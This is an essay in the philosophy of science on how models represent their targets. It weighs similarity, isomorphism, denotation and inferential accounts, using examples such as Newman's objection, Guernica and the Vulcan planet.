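Shared structure is harder to come by than similarity, at least if we settle in advance which relations have to match. Even so, quite different systems can have the same structure. Frigg takes the example of a pendulum and an electric circuit from a 1989 paper by Kroes. If a pendulum of length ℓ swings without friction through a small angle θ, then

d²θ/dt² + (g/ℓ)θ = 0

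where t is time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If a capacitor of capacitance C discharges through a coil of inductance L, in a circuit without resistance, then

d²q/dt² + (1/LC)q = 0

where q is the charge on the capacitor. When g/ℓ equals 1/LC, the charge rises and falls exactly as the angle does. For example, a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing across and back, and the charge in a circuit with a coil of 10.2 henries and a capacitor of 0.01 farads completes its cycle in the same time. Mapping angle to charge, and the rate at which the angle changes to the current, preserves the whole pattern of motion.

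A model of the pendulum is therefore also isomorphic to the circuit, but, as Frigg says, it represents only the pendulum. The diffusion equation raised a similar problem, in which a student mistook a model's target. The problem also arises when nobody is mistaken or even using a model, since a clock and a circuit can match without either representing the other. If an engineer decides to study the pendulum by taking measurements from the circuit, the circuit will represent the pendulum for her, although its charge behaves just as it did before.

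A structural theorist could require a more detailed match, which would reduce the number of accidental matches but wouldn't guarantee that only the right target remains. Real pendulums and circuits lose energy in different ways, so a model that included these losses might fit the pendulum and not the circuit. But the model would still fit a second pendulum built to the same specification.

Mathematicians studied Hilbert spaces, which extend the geometry of lengths and angles to spaces that may have infinitely many dimensions, before physicists used them in quantum theory. They also studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein applied them to spacetime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which credits the argument to a 2002 paper by Frigg, says that if representation were just isomorphism, we would have to conclude that Hilbert invented quantum mechanics and Riemann discovered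 general relativity.

That conclusion is a little too strong. A structural theorist could say that Hilbert's spaces always represented quantum systems, but that Hilbert did not know it, and that inventing a theory requires knowing what it is about. This answer gets the history right, but it has the strange consequence that a page of mathematics written with no physical system in mind would be about every system that matches it, including those that no physicist ever finds.

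### Newman's objection

In these examples the relations in the target are familiar. If the target only needs to have some relation with the right structure, shared structure becomes almost as easy to find as shared properties. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman proved this in a criticism of Bertrand Russell's claim, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), that we know only the structure of the unperceived world.

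Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, takes the example of a random collection of people. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between two dots whenever the two people know each other, the drawing is isomorphic to the group. Someone who knows that the lines stand for acquaintance can find out who knows whom. But Newman shows that someone who knows only that some relation among the people has the structure of the drawing has learned almost nothing. His argument, in the notation for structures used earlier, runs as follows.

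1. Let ⟨U, R⟩ be the structure of the vehicle, where R is a relation between two objects, and let U′ be any set with as many objects as U.
2. Since the two sets have the same number of objects, there is a function f that pairs the objects in U one to one with the objects in U′. Choose any such function.
3. Define a relation R′ on U′ as follows: R′ holds from f(x) to f(y) exactly when R holds from x to y.
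4. By this definition, f is an isomorphism from ⟨U, R⟩ to ⟨U′, R′⟩.

Any set of the right size has a relation with the required structure, whatever its objects are. The claim that U′ has such a relation therefore gives us no information about U′ beyond the number of its objects.

The list of stations on the branch line has four objects, the names "Ashby", "Barton", "Corley" and "Denby", with the relation "stands directly above". Suppose we pair them, in that order, with a target made up of a teapot, a shoe, an oak and the moon. Let R′ hold only from the teapot to the shoe, from the shoe to the oak and from the oak to the moon. The list is then isomorphic to the target under R′.

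We can always find such a relation because set theory counts any set of ordered pairs as a two-place relation. Four objects form sixteen ordered pairs, including those that pair an object with itself. A relation may include or leave out each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations on the four objects. Twenty-four of them have the structure of the list, one for each way of matching the names to the objects. Together, the relations have 3,044 different structures, and any four objects have relations with all of these structures.

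If relations like R′ count, the isomorphism account implies that the list of stations represents the group made up of the teapot, the shoe, the oak and the moon, along with every other group of four things. Requiring the mapping to preserve several relations would not help, because we can define a counterpart for each in the same way. An isomorphic embedding of the vehicle in the target is even easier to find, since the target only needs at least as many objects as the vehicle. Callender and Cohen argue more generally that some isomorphism or similarity always connects two arbitrary things, so an account that does not specify the right kind is vacuous. They add that attempts to specify it have been too narrow to cover the variety of scientific representations.

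### Natural and important relations

One reply is that R′ is not a genuine relation, because we made it up by listing pairs. Newman considers a reply of this kind on Russell's behalf. He calls a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the objects it does hold between, and "real" otherwise. In his example, a fictitious relation connects an event named a with each of three others, named α, β and γ. But the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects the same pairs, and it is real by this definition. Newman thinks a real relation can always be constructed in a similar way, because anyone who knows one structure of the events can use it to name them.

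Russell would then have to say that the relation between alphabets is real but trivial, and that only important relations count. Newman answers that we cannot compare the importance of relations if all we know about them is which objects they connect. He concludes that Russell must allow us direct knowledge of at least one relation among unperceived events, such as being causally next to each other. But then we know something about those events besides their structure.

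*Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* proposes to replace importance with precedence in time. A construct that depends on an earlier theory is inferior to that theory, other things being equal. This seems to deal with the alphabets, since the names come from a structure we already had. The paper calls the criterion impersonal, but the order it relies on emerges as someone collects observations, so the criterion would be awkward for a theory of representation that leaves inquirers out.

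Structural theorists of representation are in a better position than Russell, because they need not claim that structure is all we know. They can require a vehicle to match its target in natural or causally relevant relations. "Lies between" is such a relation for stations, because it affects which trains pass through which places. R′ has no effect on teapots or oaks, so under this requirement the list of stations no longer represents them.

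This reply works against Newman's construction, but it doesn't answer the objection from the pendulum and the circuit. Angle, charge and current are natural quantities if any are, and causal laws govern all of them, so the match between the two systems meets the new requirement.

It is also unclear what makes a relation natural. If only the relations of fundamental physics count, the Phillips-Newlyn machine has nothing to match in Guatemala, since income and interest rates do not appear in physics. If every causally relevant relation counts, most targets have many natural relations. Whether two households live next to each other, earn similar amounts or send their children to the same school may affect where each of them moves. A sociologist's diagram of who lives next to whom might also happen to match the pattern of shared schools. Both relations are causally relevant, but the diagram represents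 only one of them. We could identify which one by asking what the sociologist was studying, but a naturalist cannot appeal to that.

### Structure under a description

The same difficulty affects the choice of objects, as the methane molecule showed. Frigg makes a similar point about the solar system, which physicists usually describe as ten spinning spheres, the Sun and the nine planets recognised when he wrote. They could instead take the individual atoms as the objects. They could also count every combination of the ten bodies as an object, such as the Earth and Mars together, which would give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 objects. Planets and atoms are both ordinary objects of physics, though the combinations may look contrived. Frigg uses this to distinguish his point from Newman's. The structures he has in mind reflect physically relevant features of the system, so banning artificial relations will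 not remove them.

Frigg also argues that having a structure is abstract in Nancy Cartwright's sense. Travelling is abstract in this sense because a person can travel only by doing something more specific, such as sitting in a moving train, and on that occasion her travelling consists in doing that. Similarly, two iron rods stand in a relation only if one is hotter or longer than the other, or if they are related in some equally specific way. Frigg concludes that a target has a structure only if some more concrete description is true of it.

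A structural theorist can accept that an object's structure depends on how it is described, since the relations described can exist beforehand. One rod can be hotter than another before anybody describes them. But she has to say which descriptions count. If any true description counts, there will be many accidental matches. If the vehicle and target must match under the relevant description, something other than the match has to make that description relevant.

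### Denotation without inference

Denotation avoids the problem of accidental matches, because stipulation can pick out a single target however many other things the vehicle resembles. Suárez argues that denotation is still not sufficient, using the example of two pens and a sheet of paper that stand for two ships and the sea. By moving the pens across the paper, we can work out that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may crash. If he had instead stipulated that the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, each object would still have a target, but moving them would no longer show that two ships might crash. Both stipulations establish denotation, so something else must explain why only the first lets us draw this conclusion about the ships.

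The second arrangement lacks the specific information that Suárez expects a scientific representation to convey. He also gives an example from physics, an equation that physicists use to describe how the state of a quantum particle changes during a measurement. Somebody could adopt the equation as a sign for nuclear fission, but even an expert could not use it to infer anything specific about fission. He accepts that having a target may be enough for some ordinary representations, such as conventional signs. His argument therefore counts against denotation as an account of scientific representation, or of any representation that people can reason with.

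Callender and Cohen can answer, as they do about the salt shaker, that a poorly chosen vehicle still represents its target. They treat the choice of vehicle as a practical matter, in science as elsewhere. Scientists usually want to differentiate the functions they work with, so they avoid functions that cannot be differentiated anywhere. They do not use live jellyfish as models, because jellyfish can sting. On this view, the pens make better ships than the paper does, but both arrangements represent ships on the sea.

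Frigg and Nguyen answer that this amounts to dropping the surrogative reasoning condition, and that someone still has to explain how we learn from models, even if that is a matter of pragmatics. They consider a dinner guest who notices that the salt shaker is to the right of the pepper mill and infers that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. Her inference depends on a correspondence between right and east as well as on what the two objects stand for. Callender and Cohen can agree, since they never claimed that stipulating a target explains successful inference.

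The disagreement is only partly about how to use the word "representation". The salt shaker, like a name, has a target but cannot be inaccurate about it. If it is merely a very poor representation, as Callender and Cohen suggest, it is poor in a different way from a map that puts a town on the wrong coast, and denotation alone does not explain the difference.

### The Humpty Dumpty problem

Stipulation may not even be enough to give a model a target, since Humpty Dumpty cannot change what "glory" means just by deciding that it means something else. Frigg and Nguyen observe that the original debate was about meaning, though it plausibly extends to denotation. Philosophers of language now discuss the problem mainly for words such as "this" and "that", which seem to depend on the speaker's intentions more than other words do. Even for these words, philosophers who explain denotation by intention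 have had to add further conditions. Frigg and Nguyen find it hard to see how stipulation alone could determine what a scientific model denotes when it is not enough for the word "that".

This doubt applies less to Callender and Cohen's own examples than to their general claim. Revere's lanterns depended on an agreement between two people, which is much closer to an ordinary convention than Humpty Dumpty's private decision. Boesch's *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017) goes further, arguing that a scientific model represents its target only through "licensing", the activities by which a scientific community establishes the representation.

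The Humpty Dumpty problem is an objection to Stipulative Fiat, the view that a user's decision is enough to make V represent T. It does not affect the claim that V represents T if and only if V denotes T, because a defender of that claim can accept that denotation requires a shared practice or a causal history as well as an intention. The example of the pens and the paper would still be a problem for her. A whole community could agree to let the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, and nobody in it would be any better able to predict a collision.

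## The argument from variety and the necessity objection

A philosopher can hold that similarity or shared structure is necessary for representation but not sufficient. Poznic holds this about similarity, and Ghins about homomorphism. Two of Suárez's arguments, the argument from variety and the non-necessity argument, seem to count against this position. Both start from vehicles for which similarity or isomorphism looks like the wrong relation, but they support different conclusions.

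The argument from variety requires only a user who reasons without relying on the relation, even if the relation holds. For example, a walker who plans a route by measuring distances on a map may never notice that its lakes are the same blue as the real ones, so the similarity of colour exists but is not her means. The non-necessity argument, by contrast, requires a vehicle that represents its target even though the relation doesn't hold.

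### Four ways to reason with a vehicle

Suárez bases the argument from variety on the large range of means that scientists use. In 2003 he discussed four cases.

- A scale model of a bridge: an engineer relies on the similarities between the model and the bridge. Suárez denies that isomorphism is the means here, because isomorphism relates structures and she is comparing two physical objects.
- A graph of a bridge: apart from its shape and proportions, the sheet of paper has nothing interesting in common with the bridge. Suárez says that isomorphism captures this better than similarity does, as it does for maps and plans.
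- The billiard-ball model of a gas: a physicist relies on the positive analogy between the balls and the molecules.
- An equation for the state of a quantum particle: a physicist solves the equation and takes the solution to describe the particle. She relies on rules of calculation and on conventions about what the symbols stand for.

Suárez concludes that neither similarity nor isomorphism comes close to covering the full range of means of representation. In *Mauricio Suárez, Inference and Representation*, a review of Suárez's 2024 book, Nguyen (2025) reports the stronger claim that scientists rarely reason by means of structural mappings, even when their models are mathematical.

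Poznic doubts that the two bridge cases differ in the way Suárez suggests. The scale model and the real bridge both have a geometrical structure, so a user could rely on an isomorphism between those structures. Suárez speaks of a "similarity of structure" between the graph and the bridge, and he grants that isomorphism is a case of similarity. A similarity theorist can therefore say that both cases rely on similarity. Poznic also asks how to count means. If two engineers use different means when they compare different features of the model and the bridge, we need a theory for each engineer, and more theories as users and occasions multiply. If both means are forms of similarity, one theory may be enough.

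The equation is harder to fit in. Take the ecologists' equation x′ = Rx(1 − x), with R = 2 and a starting density of 0.1. The next two densities are

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

2 × 0.18 × 0.82 ≈ 0.295

An ecologist calculates these numbers by multiplying, without relying on similarity. She relies on a match with the insects only when she takes 0.295 to be the density of the third generation. A defender of similarity could reply that every user relies on some such match when drawing a conclusion about the target from the vehicle. But this match is only a correspondence between a number and a density, and such a minimal correspondence might connect any vehicle to any target.

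### From many means to no single account

Representation could still have a single constituent even if no single concrete relation is the means in every case. Nguyen suggests that the constituent may be "multiply realized" by the various means. In the same way, a sundial and a quartz watch work by different mechanisms, but both, like all clocks, have a state that changes with the time of day in a way people can read. Frigg and Nguyen's DEKI account has a similar form, since it requires every model to come with a key but allows very different kinds of keys.

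As Nguyen reads him, Suárez infers that the means of representation cannot be its constituents because they vary from context to context, and that a general analysis of representation therefore cannot cover them. Nguyen answers that things which vary may still have a form in common. Suárez can hardly object to general accounts as such, since he offers one. In *The Pragmatics of Scientific Representation* (2002), he proposes two conditions that every scientific representation must meet, and claims that they help explain why different means succeed in their own domains. So the argument from variety counts only against accounts that name one concrete relation and hold that scientists rely on it everywhere.

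This does little to help the similarity account, because coming with a key is a different condition from being similar, and many keys do not preserve likeness. A similarity theorist who broadens "similar" to cover every key is defending a different theory under the same name.

Another response is to accept the variety and give up the search for one theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frigg and Nguyen call those who do this particularists, as opposed to universalists, who think all scientific representations fundamentally work in the same way. An X-ray photograph and a biomechanical model seem to represent an ankle joint in different ways, and a thermometer and statistical mechanics seem to represent the temperature of a gas in different ways. A particularist might hold that scale models represent by similarity, graphs by isomorphism and equations by convention.

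She would still have to explain why all of these count as representation. A definition of the form "similar, or isomorphic, or ..." would need a new entry whenever scientists invented a new style of representation, as Frigg and Nguyen expect them to. Dividing the cases also doesn't answer the non-sufficiency argument, which applies even to scale models.

The argument from variety does not threaten denotation accounts. Denotation is never anyone's only means of representation, because nobody can work out the length of a girder just from the fact that a line denotes it. But Callender and Cohen never said that it was, and they would expect the choice of a convenient vehicle to vary.

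### Guernica

The non-necessity argument threatens similarity accounts more directly. If any shared property counts, similarity is necessary for representation, but only because any two things are similar whether or not one represents the other, and Suárez dismisses this result as trivial. If only relevant similarities count, he thinks there are counterexamples, including some inaccurate models as well as vehicles that seem to have nothing relevant in common with their targets.

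Suárez's best-known example is *Guernica*, which Picasso painted in 1937 after the bombing of the Basque town of that name. According to Suárez, the painting represents the pain of the inhabitants and the more abstract threat of rising fascism in Europe, and nobody could match the canvas one to one with these things. He also mentions Mondrian's abstract paintings, which in his view move us without representing anything.

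French (2003) points out in *A Model-Theoretic Account of Representation* that if abstract paintings represent nothing, they cannot be counterexamples to the claim that representation requires isomorphism. French also notes that Mondrian thought his work represented pure relationships.

To deal with Guernica, French uses the philosopher Malcolm Budd's theory of pictures. Budd distinguishes a person's visual world from her visual field. Her visual world contains objects at various distances from her, and her visual field is what remains when we leave out the distances. If a round plate is tilted away from her, her visual world contains something round, but the plate appears as an ellipse in her visual field. On Budd's theory, a picture depicts a scene if the viewer sees the structure of its surface as isomorphic to the structure of the visual field she would have when looking at the scene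 from a certain point. Budd explains that viewers recognise the stretched skull in Holbein's The Ambassadors only from the side of the painting because they see the two structures as isomorphic only from there.

The match need not extend to every detail. A black-and-white drawing leaves the colours of its subject open. In Picasso's Head of a Girl, loops and spirals correspond to the girl's hair if we ignore other features of the drawing. French compares this to partial isomorphism, which also allows a vehicle to leave some things open.

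Budd's theory suits the horse and the grieving mother in Guernica, which have shapes that a viewer can recognise. French thinks it also accommodates the painting as a whole, but the painting represents the rise of fascism, which doesn't look like anything from any point of view. French could answer that the painting depicts people and animals and only symbolises fascism. Isomorphism would then be necessary for depiction but not for all representation. The theory is also no use to a naturalist, because it requires a viewer to perceive the match. Isaac (2019) is more cautious about such theories and suggests that we understand appeals to isomorphism as allegorical, in philosophy of science as well as in writing about art.

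French extends his defence to a scientific model that no possible system could match. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, classical mechanics governs an electron while it stays in a permitted state, and quantum theory governs its jumps between states. The lowest state is stable in the model, although classical physics implies that the electron should radiate energy and spiral into the nucleus. Where physicists did not yet understand a feature of these states, French proposes to record it as an open relation in a partial structure, so that the contradiction does not stop the model from representing. This fits the obscure parts of the model better than it fits the stability of the lowest state, because Bohr asserted that stability outright, and a structure that leaves it open omits one of his main claims.

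A defender of similarity whose theory covers only science can also set Guernica aside. Poznic does so, and adds that nobody rejects similarity accounts of models because the word "cats" is unlike a cat. But this reply doesn't deal with equations, since they are part of science.

### Equations and codes

Suárez holds that an equation, considered as signs on paper, is as unlike the phenomenon it represents as anything could be. Poznic replies that no defender of similarity ever meant to compare the signs. Scientists use an equation to specify a mathematical structure, and this structure is their model, which may well be similar to the target. French similarly observes that the ink in a photocopy of Einstein's 1905 paper is not the theory of relativity. Hudson makes the same point about the drawings of the Forth Rail Bridge in Suárez's book, noting that owning two copies of the book does not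 give him two models of the bridge.

The reply defends the similarity account by changing what counts as the vehicle. An ecologist can hand a colleague a page with an equation on it and tell her that it is about the insects in a certain field. If the page represents the insects, it does so without resembling them. If only the mathematical structure represents them, it has no physical properties to share with the insects, so it can resemble them only in structure. For mathematical models, Poznic's similarity account therefore becomes a structural account and faces the same problems.

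Some structural theorists argue that a mapping is present even when a vehicle looks nothing like its target. Ghins, in *Bas van Fraassen on Success and Adequacy in Representing and Modelling*, accepts that we could use a photograph of the Atomium in Brussels to represent the Eiffel Tower. But we would need a code, and a code is a mapping between features of the photograph and features of the tower. He gives the string "czmfdq" as an example, which can represent the word "danger". The code, which he leaves to the reader, replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, and z with a:

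c → d, z → a, m → n, f → g, d → e, q → r

Under another code, Ghins notes, the same string represents "change".

This makes a mapping necessary, but it constrains the vehicle very little. The six letters of the string are all different, so for any word of six different letters, such as "planet" or "bridge", some one-to-one code will turn the string into it. The choice of code alone determines which of these words is the target. The same lesson follows from Newman's result about relations.

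Ghins's condition is easy to meet in another way. He imagines drawing his desk with a round top because he believes it is round. If he is wrong, he says, he has still represented the desk, though incorrectly. The mapping therefore connects the drawing with features he attributes to the desk, which the desk may not have. This protects the structural account from the objection about inaccuracy, but the relation it requires is no longer between the vehicle and the target as it really is.

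### What counts as relevant

Poznic requires similarity in relevant respects. Whether this requirement is trivial depends on how we understand "relevant". There are at least three options.

- The relevant respects are those in which the vehicle and the target happen to be alike. The condition then excludes nothing.
- The relevant respects are those in which the vehicle represents the target. Suárez considers a definition of this kind and objects that it is circular. It also implies that no representation is badly wrong about its target. Thomson's model represents the positive charge of an atom as spread throughout it, so the model would represent atoms only if the charge really were spread out in roughly that way.
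- The relevant respects are those that matter to the scientists' research question. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will sway in the wind needs a model with the right shape and stiffness, whatever its colour.

Poznic argues that the research question settles which respects are relevant before the modelling starts, so a similarity theorist need not give a general criterion. This avoids the circle and makes the condition informative, because a model can fail to meet it. But it is easy to find models that fail to meet it and still represent their targets. Thomson's model is a model of the atom, even though it gets the arrangement of charge wrong, which is what physicists in his day wanted to know about. Poznic could reply that the model gets other things right, such as the presence of electrons, but if he then counts those as the relevant respects, he is choosing them to protect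 his claim. On each reading, the condition either excludes nothing or excludes some representations merely because they are bad.

His positive argument is that similarity explains why inferences from a model are correct. It would be a miracle, he says, if a model led us to true claims about a target it did not resemble. This is plausible for scale models but less so for thermometers, because a column of mercury is not much like warm air. The reading is reliable because the column lengthens as the air gets warmer, so lengths and temperatures have the same order. A similarity theorist may call that a similarity, and it does help to explain why thermometers work. But a broken thermometer also has a target, since it gives the wrong temperature for this room and not for some other room. A vehicle can therefore represent its target without supporting the correct inferences that the argument from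 miracles is meant to explain.

### Unicorn-pictures and models of the ether

Denotation accounts face their own necessity objection. If representation requires denotation, a painting cannot represent a unicorn, because there are no unicorns to denote. Yet many paintings seem to represent unicorns. Nineteenth-century models of the ether raise the same problem in science, because the ether does not exist either.

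Similarity and isomorphism accounts also fail on a plain reading, since a model cannot be similar to an ether that does not exist. Budd's theory of pictures may avoid this problem, because it compares a painted surface with a visual field, and people know roughly how a unicorn would look. But then the painting matches an experience someone might have, and there is still no unicorn for it to represent.

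Goodman answers that "picture of a unicorn" conflates what a picture denotes with what kind of picture it is. "Picture of Churchill" describes a relation between a picture and a man, whereas "unicorn-picture" describes only a kind of picture, as "landscape" does. A picture can belong to that kind whether or not unicorns exist. Conversely, a vehicle can represent a dog without being a dog-representation, as in Frigg and Nguyen's example of a lightning bolt that represents the fastest greyhound at the races. The distinction also explains how a unicorn-picture differs from a dragon-picture. Neither denotes anything, but they belong to different kinds.

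The distinction carries over to models, because on the DEKI account an object can have an interpretation without having a target. Frigg and Nguyen's example is a model of a bridge that nobody ever builds. The model is a bridge-representation, and under its interpretation it exemplifies properties such as stability, so engineers can study it and perhaps decide not to build the bridge.

This may seem to treat fictional cases as second-class. In Suárez's account of scientific fictions, the ether was extremely productive in mathematical and experimental inference over a long period. Physicists' confidence in its existence rose and fell during that time, but the character of their reasoning did not change with it. Two cases from the work of the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier allow a neater comparison. In 1846 he used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should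 be, and observers found Neptune. In 1859 he proposed that further matter inside Mercury's orbit explained its motion, and astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan, which does not exist. If denotation is necessary for representation, a model of Neptune represented a planet and a model of Vulcan did not, although astronomers could have built and used both models in the same way.

Frigg and Nguyen have a good defence. Both models are planet-representations, and both exemplify an orbit and a mass, so a denotation theorist can explain why astronomers reasoned with them in the same way. The model of Vulcan lacks only a planet to denote and to ascribe these properties to. This difference explains why only one of the searches could succeed. Arnon Levy goes further and argues that a supposed model without a target is not a model at all. Frigg and Nguyen doubt that this fits scientific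 practice, since scientists commonly use models that they openly acknowledge have no targets.

A denotation theorist can also find real targets for some of these vehicles. The model of Vulcan can denote the solar system and represent it as having an extra planet, and a model of the ether can denote light and represent it as a wave in a medium. Both are then ordinary inaccurate representations, which fits the fact that the scientists who believed in Vulcan and the ether were mistaken about the solar system and light. The unbuilt bridge is different, because an engineer who models a bridge she may never build isn't mistaken about what exists.

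Suárez prefers to drop the requirement of denotation and, as Hudson reports, replaces it with representational force, or "denotative function". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this notion with allowing for targetless models, because a vehicle can have representational force even if its target does not exist. The models of Neptune and Vulcan would then have the same status. But representational force was supposed to be the capacity to lead a competent user to a target, and it is unclear what the model of Vulcan leads her to. If it leads her only to the thought of a small planet close to the Sun, Goodman's distinction already explains that.

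## Accounts that add users and inferences

A similarity theorist need not require that a vehicle actually resemble its target. She can require only that somebody propose that it does. Giere (2010), in *An agent-based conception of models and scientific representation*, holds that agents intend to use a model to represent a part of the world for some purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frigg and Nguyen combine this formula with his earlier notion of a theoretical hypothesis. The result is roughly this:

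V represents T if and only if someone uses V to represent T by proposing, for some purpose, that V is similar to T in certain respects and to certain degrees

In the structural version, the user proposes that V and T have isomorphic structures. Frigg and Nguyen consider this consistent with what van Fraassen (2008) and Bueno and French (2011) wrote about the role of use in representation. Both versions give up naturalism, because whether V represents T depends on what someone does with V.

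### What a proposal can fix

These accounts can allow for inaccuracy without setting a threshold of similarity, because a proposal can be false. The misdrawn map puts town B above town A, although A lies north of B. It still represents the land because the mapmaker proposed that the order of the dots matches the order of the towns. His proposal can also specify which dot goes with which town, and then it doesn't matter that a different pairing would make the map isomorphic to the land.

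Under these accounts, accidental likeness is also not enough for representation. Putnam's ant proposed nothing about Churchill, so its line does not represent him. A circuit that matches a pendulum does not represent it until someone, such as an engineer, proposes to use it that way. Newman's result is also less troubling, because a user can name the relation she has in mind, such as "lies between" for stations on a railway. Proposing only that the target has some relation with the right structure would be trivial.

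The content of the hypothesis does not determine which object is the vehicle, although Frigg and Nguyen suggest that the hypothesis can introduce the asymmetry that similarity lacks. "The graph is similar to the bridge in its proportions" is true exactly when "the bridge is similar to the graph in its proportions" is true. The engineer makes the graph the vehicle by using it to stand for the bridge. That is why the word "represent" appears on the right of the definition as well as on the left, and deleting it from the right would bring back the problem of symmetry.

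A user still cannot straightforwardly propose that a model is similar to the ether, because the ether does not exist. The argument from variety also still applies in part. The similarity version requires every user to propose a similarity, but a traveller who matches the colours on the London Underground map to railway lines does not suppose that the tracks have those colours.

### Whether the relation becomes idle

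Frigg and Nguyen conclude that, once the user and her intentions are added, they alone make V a representation of T. V can represent T even if the proposed similarity does not hold, so similarity is not necessary. They give it one of two other roles. It may characterise a style of representation, since proposing that a model shares its target's causal structure is one way among others of representing the target. Or it may set a standard of accuracy, so that a representation is accurate if the proposed similarity holds. They make the same point about isomorphism. Giere seems to concede the point about similarity, since he wrote in 2004 that it was probably not the only way for models to represent.

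They are right about actual similarity, but the proposed similarity still has a use. Someone who stipulates that a salt shaker represents Madagascar only gives it a target. An engineer who proposes that her graph has the bridge's proportions also tells her colleagues what they may conclude from the length of a line, which helps to explain how they can reason with the graph. However, a code that preserves no likeness could explain this equally well, so there is no reason to include similarity in the definition.

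Toon thinks that appealing to the role of scientists is a promising way to defend similarity accounts, but that Giere's account does not capture what scientists do when they use a model to represent the world.

Chakravartty (2009), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, argues that the two kinds of theory need not compete. Theories that appeal to similarity or mappings, which he calls informational, describe what scientific representations are, considered as things that carry knowledge. Theories that appeal to use and inference, which he calls functional, describe what scientists do when they represent something. He compares them to two ways of describing an object's mass, one in units and the other by how the object is disposed to accelerate under a force. Both can be correct, and neither replaces the other.

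Chakravartty thinks informational theorists never meant similarity to be sufficient for representation. They take it for granted that a representation is about something, and in science this depends on human intentions. French imagined the wind and the sea carving the equations of special relativity into a beach, and suggested that the marks would represent relativistic phenomena whatever anyone intended. Chakravartty replies that we are tempted to agree only because we already intend to use marks of that shape to represent those phenomena.

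He defends the claim that similarity is necessary. Like Poznic, he argues that without similarity, successful inferences would be a miracle, and he compares a target with the content of an equation, not with the chalk marks used to write it.

This argument concerns vehicles that support successful inferences. Chakravartty thinks it is a matter of convention whether a hopelessly inaccurate model counts as a representation. If it does, he says, informational theories are theories of accurate representation, and this qualification is harmless. This brings him close to Frigg and Nguyen, who also allow similarity to set a standard of accuracy. But a philosopher who wanted similarity to constitute representation now needs another explanation of why a very bad model represents its target.

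### Suárez's two conditions

Suárez starts from use and inference and does not look for a deeper relation to explain them. On his inferential conception, V represents T only if two conditions hold.

- Force: V's representational force points to T.
- Inferential capacity: V allows competent and informed users to draw specific inferences about T.

Representational force is an object's capacity to lead a competent user to the target. It depends on intended uses, so an object has none until people mean to use it as a representation, and its force can vary with the use. For example, people can use a spiral staircase to represent the mechanics of a spring or the structure of DNA. For someone who knows both uses, the staircase has a double force.

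An inference is specific if an arbitrarily chosen sign could not have supported it as well, so the second condition excludes mere names and emblems. The condition does not require anybody to draw the inferences, whereas Hughes's account requires someone to carry out a demonstration. For example, a gallery visitor may realise that a canvas represents something even though she knows too little history to learn anything from it.

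Suárez observes that work on one condition can affect the other. For example, physicists studied the consequences of a general equation for how a quantum particle's state changes under random disturbances. Their inferences led them to a simpler equation and gave them a reason to accept it as representing a measurement.

Suárez calls his approach deflationary, by analogy with deflationary theories of truth. On a simple version of such a theory, saying that it is true that snow is white is just saying that snow is white, and truth has no hidden nature to discover. Suárez similarly treats force and inferential capacity as surface features of representation. He does not claim that they are sufficient, and he expects each particular case to meet some stronger condition as well, such as similarity or isomorphism.

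### Testing the conception against the five arguments

Suárez claims that his conception avoids all five of his arguments against similarity and isomorphism. It clearly avoids the argument from variety, because it allows users to rely on any means they like.

He answers the problem of inaccuracy by pointing out that people can draw an inference correctly and still reach a false conclusion. He imagines a photograph of himself in a crowd, waving the Union Jack at the Queen's parade. A competent and informed viewer might infer that he is British, which he is not. Similarly, a driver who reads the misdrawn map correctly will conclude that B is north of A. The map meets the inferential condition because it supports this conclusion, even though the conclusion is false. The same answer deals with the part of the non-necessity argument that depends on inaccurate models. The account also allows equations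 to represent, since neither condition requires a vehicle to resemble its target.

The logical argument, the objection from mistargeting and the non-sufficiency argument are all objections to the claim that some condition is sufficient for representation. Suárez offers only necessary conditions, so these arguments could not refute his conception whatever the conditions were. But Poznic defends the claim that V represents T only if they are similar, which also states only a necessary condition, so the arguments do not refute it either. Avoiding these three objections therefore gives Suárez no advantage over a similarity theorist who claims only that similarity is necessary.

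Suárez's appeal to force gives him an advantage. A man who looks like the figure in Velázquez's portrait of Innocent X meets the similarity condition, but the portrait's force points to the Pope, not to him. The graph's force also points to the bridge but not back. The conception gets these cases right, but it does so by including the direction of representation in the definition of force. Frigg and Nguyen report the worry that force sheds little light on representation unless it is analysed. Suárez refuses to explain it by a stronger relation such as denotation, because he thinks this would be incompatible with deflationism. Anyone who doubts deflationism will want to know more about how intended uses give a vehicle one target rather than another.

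The inferential condition also depends on users, although Suárez wrote in 2004 that it in no way depends on an agent's existence or activity. If one town is drawn above another on a map, we can conclude that it is further north only if the top of the map is north. If mapmakers put south at the top, the same dots would support the opposite conclusion. According to Hudson, Suárez's 2024 book distinguishes vertical rules, for reasoning within the vehicle, from horizontal rules, for reasoning from the vehicle to the target, and ties the horizontal rules to social purposes. The convention about north is a horizontal rule, so the map's inferential capacity depends on people's purposes as well as on its internal structure.

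Hudson also objects that inferential practices do not explain their own success. The numbers of predators and prey in the Adriatic might fit a pair of equations by coincidence. He argues that to rule this out we need something in the world that corresponds to the model, and he thinks that looking for it means abandoning inferentialism. Suárez could reply that this objection concerns why a model is reliable, not what makes it a representation.

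### Contessa's interpretation account

In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, Contessa asks why we should adopt a deflationary attitude from the start, since some other set of necessary and sufficient conditions might succeed even if the simple similarity and isomorphism accounts fail. He also finds Suárez's position ambiguous, because it could mean either that representation has no deeper features or that its deeper features differ from case to case. He thinks Suárez makes our ability to reason from models to their targets seem mysterious.

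Contessa explains this ability by saying that the user interprets the vehicle (V) in terms of the target (T). On his account, V is an epistemic representation of T for a user if and only if she adopts such an interpretation. Frigg and Nguyen summarise this as a process with three steps.

1. She takes V to denote T.
2. She takes each relevant object in V to denote exactly one object in T, and leaves out none of the relevant objects in T.
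3. She takes each relevant property or relation in V to denote one of the same type in T, again leaving none out.

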